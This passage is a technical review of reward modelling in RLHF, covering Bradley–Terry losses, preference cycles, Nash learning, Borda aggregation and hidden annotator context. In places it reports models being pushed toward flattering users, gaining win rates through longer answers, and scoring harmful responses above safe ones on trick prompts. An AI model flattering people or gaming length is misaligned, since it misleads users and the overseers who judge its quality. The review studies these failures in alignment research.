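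On their project page, Sun and colleagues liken comparing responses only within the same prompt to having young footballers play only within their own city. Without matches between cities, nobody can tell how players from different cities compare. But a match has a result that does not depend on anyone's scale, whereas an annotator comparing a condolence letter with a sorting program has to decide what "better" means across the two tasks.

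Shen and colleagues concede that cross-prompt labels make sense only if people judge all responses on one common scale. They add that this is most plausible for nearly identical prompts, and that a reward that changes abruptly from prompt to prompt would transfer badly. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) starts from the stricter view that the Bradley–Terry model applies to directly comparable items. It gives every prompt its own Bradley–Terry model and treats the reward model as one set of weights that has to fit them all.

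Cross-prompt training improved selection among answers to a single prompt, so the arbitrary offsets did not stop the learners from finding useful features. But a golden reward model applies its offsets consistently, and people might not when they compare, for example, a letter with a program. Only an experiment in which people label both same-prompt and cross-prompt pairs could settle whether the advantage holds for human annotations.

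### Later changes to the Bradley–Terry loss

More recent experiments fine-tune whole language models and keep the pairwise comparison, but change how the loss treats it.

*When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025; ICML 2026) examines which pairs dominate training. The size of the gradient on the last layer's weights is the error in the predicted preference multiplied by the distance between the two responses' internal representations. If the reward model is equally wrong about two pairs, but the representations in one are ten times as far apart, that pair changes those weights ten times as much. For the rest of the network, the distance limits how large the update can be, provided the representations vary smoothly.

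The pairs with the smallest updates often differ only subtly, like a correct program and a copy with one fatal bug. On RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, reasoning problems had the smallest distances and the smallest gradients. Xie and colleagues' fix, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by the recent average distance divided by that pair's own distance, so a pair half as far apart as the average counts double. They trained Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B models on two datasets of 80,000 pairs each. NormBT improved results consistently, with gains of over 5% on the reasoning problems.

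Calling the distance effect a bias is debatable. In the Fisher information formula, pairs with larger feature differences provide more information about the weights. But the formula treats the features as fixed, while a fine-tuned model still has to learn features that separate the correct program from the buggy one, which requires a strong signal from close pairs. Annotators may also mislabel close pairs most often, so NormBT could amplify bad labels. Xie and colleagues argue for NormBT when the data is well curated.

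Hong and colleagues address a different failure, in which a reward model improves on familiar data but gets worse on new prompts or on responses from unfamiliar language models. They trace it to the length (norm) of the model's internal representation vectors. The reward is a weighted sum of a vector's entries, so the model can widen a reward gap by making some vectors much longer than others. They add a penalty when the rewards in a training batch do not sum to zero, which discourages extreme scores. Because batches mix prompts at random, the penalty also discourages large offsets on individual prompts, which the Bradley–Terry loss does not constrain.

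They used a golden reward model to test the penalty on every combination of familiar and new prompts with familiar and new response models, and the penalty beat the plain loss in every case. With high-quality data and 8-billion-parameter models, the penalty added more than 5% on complex preference tasks. They also ran the reinforcement learning that Sun and colleagues had left out. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated comparison of chatbot answers, the resulting language model's answers were 40% shorter and its win rate rose by 7%.

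*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses human labels from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, which grade how much better one response is on a seven-level scale from −3 to +3. Developers have usually handled such grades by adding hand-picked margins or weights to the Bradley–Terry loss, as Meta did for Llama 2. Afsharrad and colleagues instead learn a set of thresholds along with the rewards. They model the chance that a grade is at or below a given level as σ(ζ − Δr), where ζ is that level's upper threshold and Δr is the reward gap. A single label then provides some information about the size of the gap, which binary choices provide only through repeated comparisons.

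With Llama 3.1 8B trained on HelpSteer2, the method made 282 errors on RewardBench, against 433 for the plain Bradley–Terry loss. The average reward gap on wrongly ranked pairs was 0.50, against 3.83 for Bradley–Terry. The smaller gap is less impressive than it looks, because the two models may use different reward scales, and the new method's penalty on large thresholds tends to shrink its scale.

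Against the hand-tuned methods, the results are mixed. Afsharrad and colleagues trained three base models on each of the two datasets and tested them on two benchmarks, which makes 12 comparisons. Their best version, which uses the same thresholds for "better" and "worse", beat all three hand-tuned methods in seven of them. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 examples it predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. The best results from fitting thresholds to an already trained reward model were 16.1% and 48.7%. (The paper also gives figures of about 55% and 85% for validation data, so its accuracy on the test set is considerably lower.)

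HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 would also be good datasets for testing the classifiers that did well on simulated labels. Afsharrad and colleagues compare only losses built on the difference between two rewards, so their results do not show whether a classifier trained on single responses performs equally well with noise in human labels.

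## Human disagreement and values: what one score can represent

The simulated annotators in those experiments all shared one true reward, so a single score could represent their preferences. Real people may make choices that fit no set of scores, disagree about which response is better, or choose something other than what they value.

### Well-ordered preferences that do not fit

Suppose people prefer response A to B, B to C and A to C, each 60% of the time. The order is A, B, C. But under Bradley–Terry, a 60% preference means a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The gap between A and C must then be about 0.81, which requires people to prefer A to C 69% of the time. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit predicts 57% for A over B, 57% for B over C and 63% for A over C.

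The Bradley–Terry model has too few parameters to match the probability for every pair. According to the review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), n responses have n(n − 1)/2 pairwise probabilities, but the model has only n − 1 parameters. For ten responses, nine parameters have to produce 45 probabilities.

Wills and colleagues measure the misfit with what they call triangle-curl. For any three responses, they add the log-odds of preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Under Bradley–Terry, each term is a difference between two scores, so the sum is zero. In the 60% example, the sum is 0.41 + 0.41 − 0.41 = 0.41. Triangle-curl is the average square of this sum over random triples of responses, and Wills and colleagues prove that it is zero exactly when Bradley–Terry fits.

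A larger network can compute more complicated scores, but it still subtracts one score from another, so it cannot remove the misfit. If the scores have a fixed cap and no preference is close to unanimous, a nonzero triangle-curl keeps the loss above the ideal minimum however large the network is.

The error from using a single score can be small. In the 60% example, the best fit has an average loss only 0.002 above the minimum, and it ranks the responses correctly. Best-of-N would be unaffected, although reinforcement learning would use distorted gaps between scores. Wills and colleagues leave estimating triangle-curl from real preference data to future work.

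In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that Bradley–Terry fits whenever the winning and losing responses to a prompt are independent draws from two distributions. The reward of a response is then the log of the ratio of its probability among winners to its probability among losers. Conversely, any preferences that fit Bradley–Terry could have been generated this way.

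Developers can meet this condition by having a strong language model write every "chosen" response and a weak one every "rejected" response. But the score may not measure quality, even if the model fits perfectly. Suppose the strong model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses, the weak one uses them in 20%, and the two differ in no other way. Bradley–Terry fits exactly and predicts that a bulleted response beats a plain one 94% of the time, even though nobody has said they prefer bullet points.

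Pukdee and colleagues show that when no set of scores fits the preferences exactly, training finds the closest approximation, weighting each pair by its frequency in the data. The fitted scores therefore depend partly on which pairs the developer chose to compare.

### Cycles

A single score fails more severely when preferences form a cycle. If three equally large groups rank three responses A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B, then two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

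Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) argue in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that a single score cannot represent cyclic preferences, which is one of their main objections to reward models. Researchers have long disputed whether individuals have cyclic preferences, but a group can have them even if each member's preferences are consistent.

Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and estimates the chance that a random person prefers the first. They look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a response and the preferred response wins. For the three equal groups, the equilibrium produces each response a third of the time. With a KL penalty on both players, the game has exactly one equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction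 & Uncertainty* (2026) extends this line of work to risk-sensitive games.

They also argue that the equilibrium responds more smoothly to changes in the population. In their example, each of three groups has one firm preference and otherwise chooses at random. The first group prefers Y to X, the second X to Z, and the third Z to Y. If the groups make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population, a policy that maximizes the Bradley–Terry reward always produces X. If the first group grows to slightly more than a third, that policy always produces Y instead, while the equilibrium barely changes from its initial mix of 34% X, 34% Y and 32% Z.

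This comparison is a little unfair to standard RLHF, because its KL penalty also keeps a small shift in the population from changing the policy much.

They also object that maximizing the average reward is not the same as winning comparisons, even when Bradley–Terry is exactly right. For example, a policy that earns a reward of 20 on 40% of its responses and 0 on the rest averages 8, but it loses about 60% of comparisons against a policy that always earns 5.

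A preference model that reads two responses at a time needs on the order of K² evaluations to compare K responses with one another. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with a general preference model that gives each response a short vector instead of a single score. In the simplest version, if one response has the vector (a, b) and the other has (c, d), the log-odds of preferring the first are ad − bc. If the second entry of every vector is 1, the log-odds become a − c, which is the Bradley–Terry model. Three vectors of length 1 spaced evenly around a circle give a cycle in which each response beats the next about 70% of the time.

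Zhang and colleagues tested this on four artificial datasets in which, for example, honesty beats truthfulness, truthfulness beats helpfulness, and helpfulness beats honesty. Their model predicted 100% of the preferences correctly, while Bradley–Terry predicted 50% to 63%. A single score can get at most two of the three pairs in such a cycle right, so 63% is close to the 67% maximum, although Zhang and colleagues describe the Bradley–Terry result as random guessing.

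On RewardBench, the general preference model raised the average score from 74.9 to 82.3 with Gemma 2B, but only from 90.6 to 91.9 with the larger Llama 3.1 8B. These gains are not evidence that people have cyclic preferences, because RewardBench checks whether a model ranks a designated better response above a worse one, and a single score could do that perfectly. The extra dimensions may instead make the model easier to train.

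Zhang and colleagues also used both kinds of model to train Llama 3 8B and compared the results on AlpacaEval 2.0. The general preference model produced higher win rates in all 12 comparisons, but also longer responses. After AlpacaEval's correction for length, it did worse than Bradley–Terry in 10 of the 12.

In reply to Munos and colleagues, Sun and colleagues ask under what assumptions Bradley–Terry would be correct. They do not dispute the counterexamples. The question is reasonable, but their assumptions exclude those cases from the start. If every response has one true utility and annotators usually pick the better response, a majority cycle cannot occur.

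### Whose preferences win

Disagreement causes trouble even without a cycle. Suppose 55% of people rank three responses A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to B and A to C, and everyone prefers B to C. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, the results are:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 55% | 72.5% | 22.5% |
| Bradley–Terry reward (A set to 0) | 0 | 0.53 | −0.99 |
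| Classifier log-odds | 0.20 | 0.97 | −1.24 |

Both methods put B first. Bradley–Terry even predicts that 63% of people prefer B to A, when only 45% do.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when all pairs are equally likely to appear, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by average win rate. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks below it. The classifier's log-odds follow the same win rates, so replacing Bradley–Terry with the classifier does not change whose preferences prevail.

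There is a good case for B, because nobody ranks it last, while 45% of people rank A last. If first place is worth 2, second place 1 and last place 0, B has an average utility of 1.45 and A has 1.10.

The case for A is that most people prefer it to either alternative. B's victory also depends on C, which nobody ranks first. If the developer removes C, A wins. A also wins if annotators compare A with B more than 4.5 times as often as they compare either with C. It seems odd that a developer's choice of which pairs to compare should decide which response people get.

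The strength of people's preferences could settle the matter, but the comparisons do not measure it. The 55% might value A at 1, B at 0.1 and C at 0, while the 45% value B at 1, C at 0.95 and A at 0.9. The rankings are the same as before, but A's average utility is now 0.96 and B's is 0.51. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons, even with unlimited data.

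"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The reward model therefore learns to give that information a low score, although it matters a great deal to the students who need it. Each user's income is "hidden context", the paper's term for anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model.

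Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, even with hidden context, Bradley–Terry usually ranks responses by average utility if people's deviations from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. Sun and colleagues make this kind of assumption about annotator bias, but it fails for a group of students who all need the same information.

The Borda count also rewards strategic lying. If the 55% in the earlier example falsely rank B last (A, C, B), the average win rates become 55% for A, 50% for C and 45% for B, so their first choice, A, wins.

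Better statistical methods cannot always reveal who disagrees with whom. Half of a population might rank three responses A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. In another population, all six possible rankings might be equally common. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, so a dataset with one comparison per person cannot distinguish them. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) cites a proof that identifying types of annotators requires rankings of at least three responses.

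### How much average utility this can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how badly a method can serve a population with differing preferences. They assume that each person has utilities between 0 and 1 and makes choices that follow Bradley–Terry with precision k. A method's distortion is the largest possible ratio, across all populations, of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves.

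With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below about k/2 when k is large. At k = 5, the best possible guarantee is about 39% of the achievable average utility. More precise annotators make the problem worse, because they nearly always pick the response they prefer, whether they prefer it slightly or strongly.

Without a KL limit, RLHF has a distortion of at least about k, twice the unavoidable amount. With a KL limit, its worst-case distortion grows exponentially in k, and is unbounded if developers select the two responses in a pair jointly instead of independently. The Nash method's distortion stays at about k/2 in every case. Gölz and colleagues note that their results also apply to Chatbot Arena, whose voters have different tastes.

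These are worst cases, and a typical population may fare much better. The Nash method does not always do better than RLHF. In the 55–45 example, it always produces A, which is the worse choice on average if people's first, second and third places are evenly spaced in utility.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's excess loss into two parts. The embedding loss comes from responses that the embedding does not distinguish, and the agreement cost comes from preferences that no single score can reproduce. A richer embedding reduces the embedding loss but can increase the agreement cost, because it exposes disagreements that a cruder embedding averages out.

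They conclude that a richer embedding can make a reward model worse overall. But if the score can be any function of the embedding, more detail cannot worsen the best possible fit, because the score need not depend on it. In their own example of a three-way cycle, merging two responses leaves the total excess loss unchanged and only moves it from agreement cost to embedding loss. Any rise in the total must therefore come from restrictions on the scores or from how they are fitted.

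### Disagreement in human labels

Dong and colleagues also used human data, including joke ratings, sushi rankings, and votes on chatbot dialogues. They turned the ratings and rankings into pairwise preferences, computed embeddings with existing language models, and fitted Bradley–Terry scores with embeddings of different sizes. The agreement cost rose with embedding size, and the total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate size. This suggests that one score does not fit these people's combined preferences, though tastes in sushi may differ more than opinions about a chatbot's answers.

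Siththaranjan and colleagues studied labels that developers use to train reward models. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets contain human comparisons made under different instructions, and combining them hides which instruction an annotator followed. The researchers trained reward models that output a range of possible utilities for each response instead of a single number. They then calculated r², the share of the variation in utility that the prompt and response explain.

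With one version of the method, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for both together. Another version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Because the levels differ between versions, the drop when the labels are combined is more informative. It shows that the method can detect a conflict between two instructions, but not how much people disagree when they follow the same instruction, because r² also falls when annotators make random mistakes.

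The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness affected reward models' scores. The researchers collected prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and paired a safe response with a harmful one for each. An ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness labels scored the harmful response higher 52% of the time. Training only on harmlessness labels cut this to 4%, but the model could no longer identify the more helpful response to ordinary prompts. A model trained on both sets of labels scored the harmful response higher 25% of the time.

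Ranking responses by a pessimistic estimate of their utility cut the rate from 32% to 13% in the second version of the method, without reducing accuracy on helpfulness. A response that one group of annotators would strongly dislike gets a low pessimistic score even if its average is high. This protects people from responses they would hate, but giving strong objections extra weight is also a decision about whose preferences count.

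### Preferences and values

Even a unanimous preference can be a poor guide to what people value. A writer who asks for feedback on a first novel may prefer praise to an accurate list of its faults but still value becoming a better writer. A comparison label records only the annotator's choice, not their values or reasons, so choosing a response for its accuracy produces the same label as choosing it for its politeness.

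*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues against treating preferences as what values consist of, as the foundation of our knowledge of values, or as the standard for what AI systems should do. It argues that researchers must give up this approach to deal properly with antisocial preferences, changing preferences, and the difficulty of inferring preferences from behavior. For example, if most annotators enjoy a joke that humiliates someone, their preferences give a reward model no basis for scoring it poorly.

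Order consistency helps only with turning choices into scores. In the 60% example, a reward model can rank all three responses correctly even though the gaps between its scores are wrong. But order consistency assumes one true order, so it cannot settle whether A or B should come first when people are split 55% to 45%. And if everyone prefers flattery to honest criticism, a reward model that ranks flattery first matches their preferences perfectly.

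The best defense of preference data is that developers can use it as evidence of quality without assuming that preferences define quality. Doctors ask patients about their pain without believing that health is whatever patients report. People can often recognize a better answer that they could not have written. Developers can make these judgments more informative by giving people time, letting them check facts, and asking about a specific standard, such as accuracy, instead of what they like. Written principles do not remove the need for such judgments, because someone still has to decide whether a response follows the principles.

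But as with confident wrong answers, comparisons alone cannot reveal a bias that annotators share. If annotators all choose praise because it is pleasant to read, developers need other evidence to find that out.
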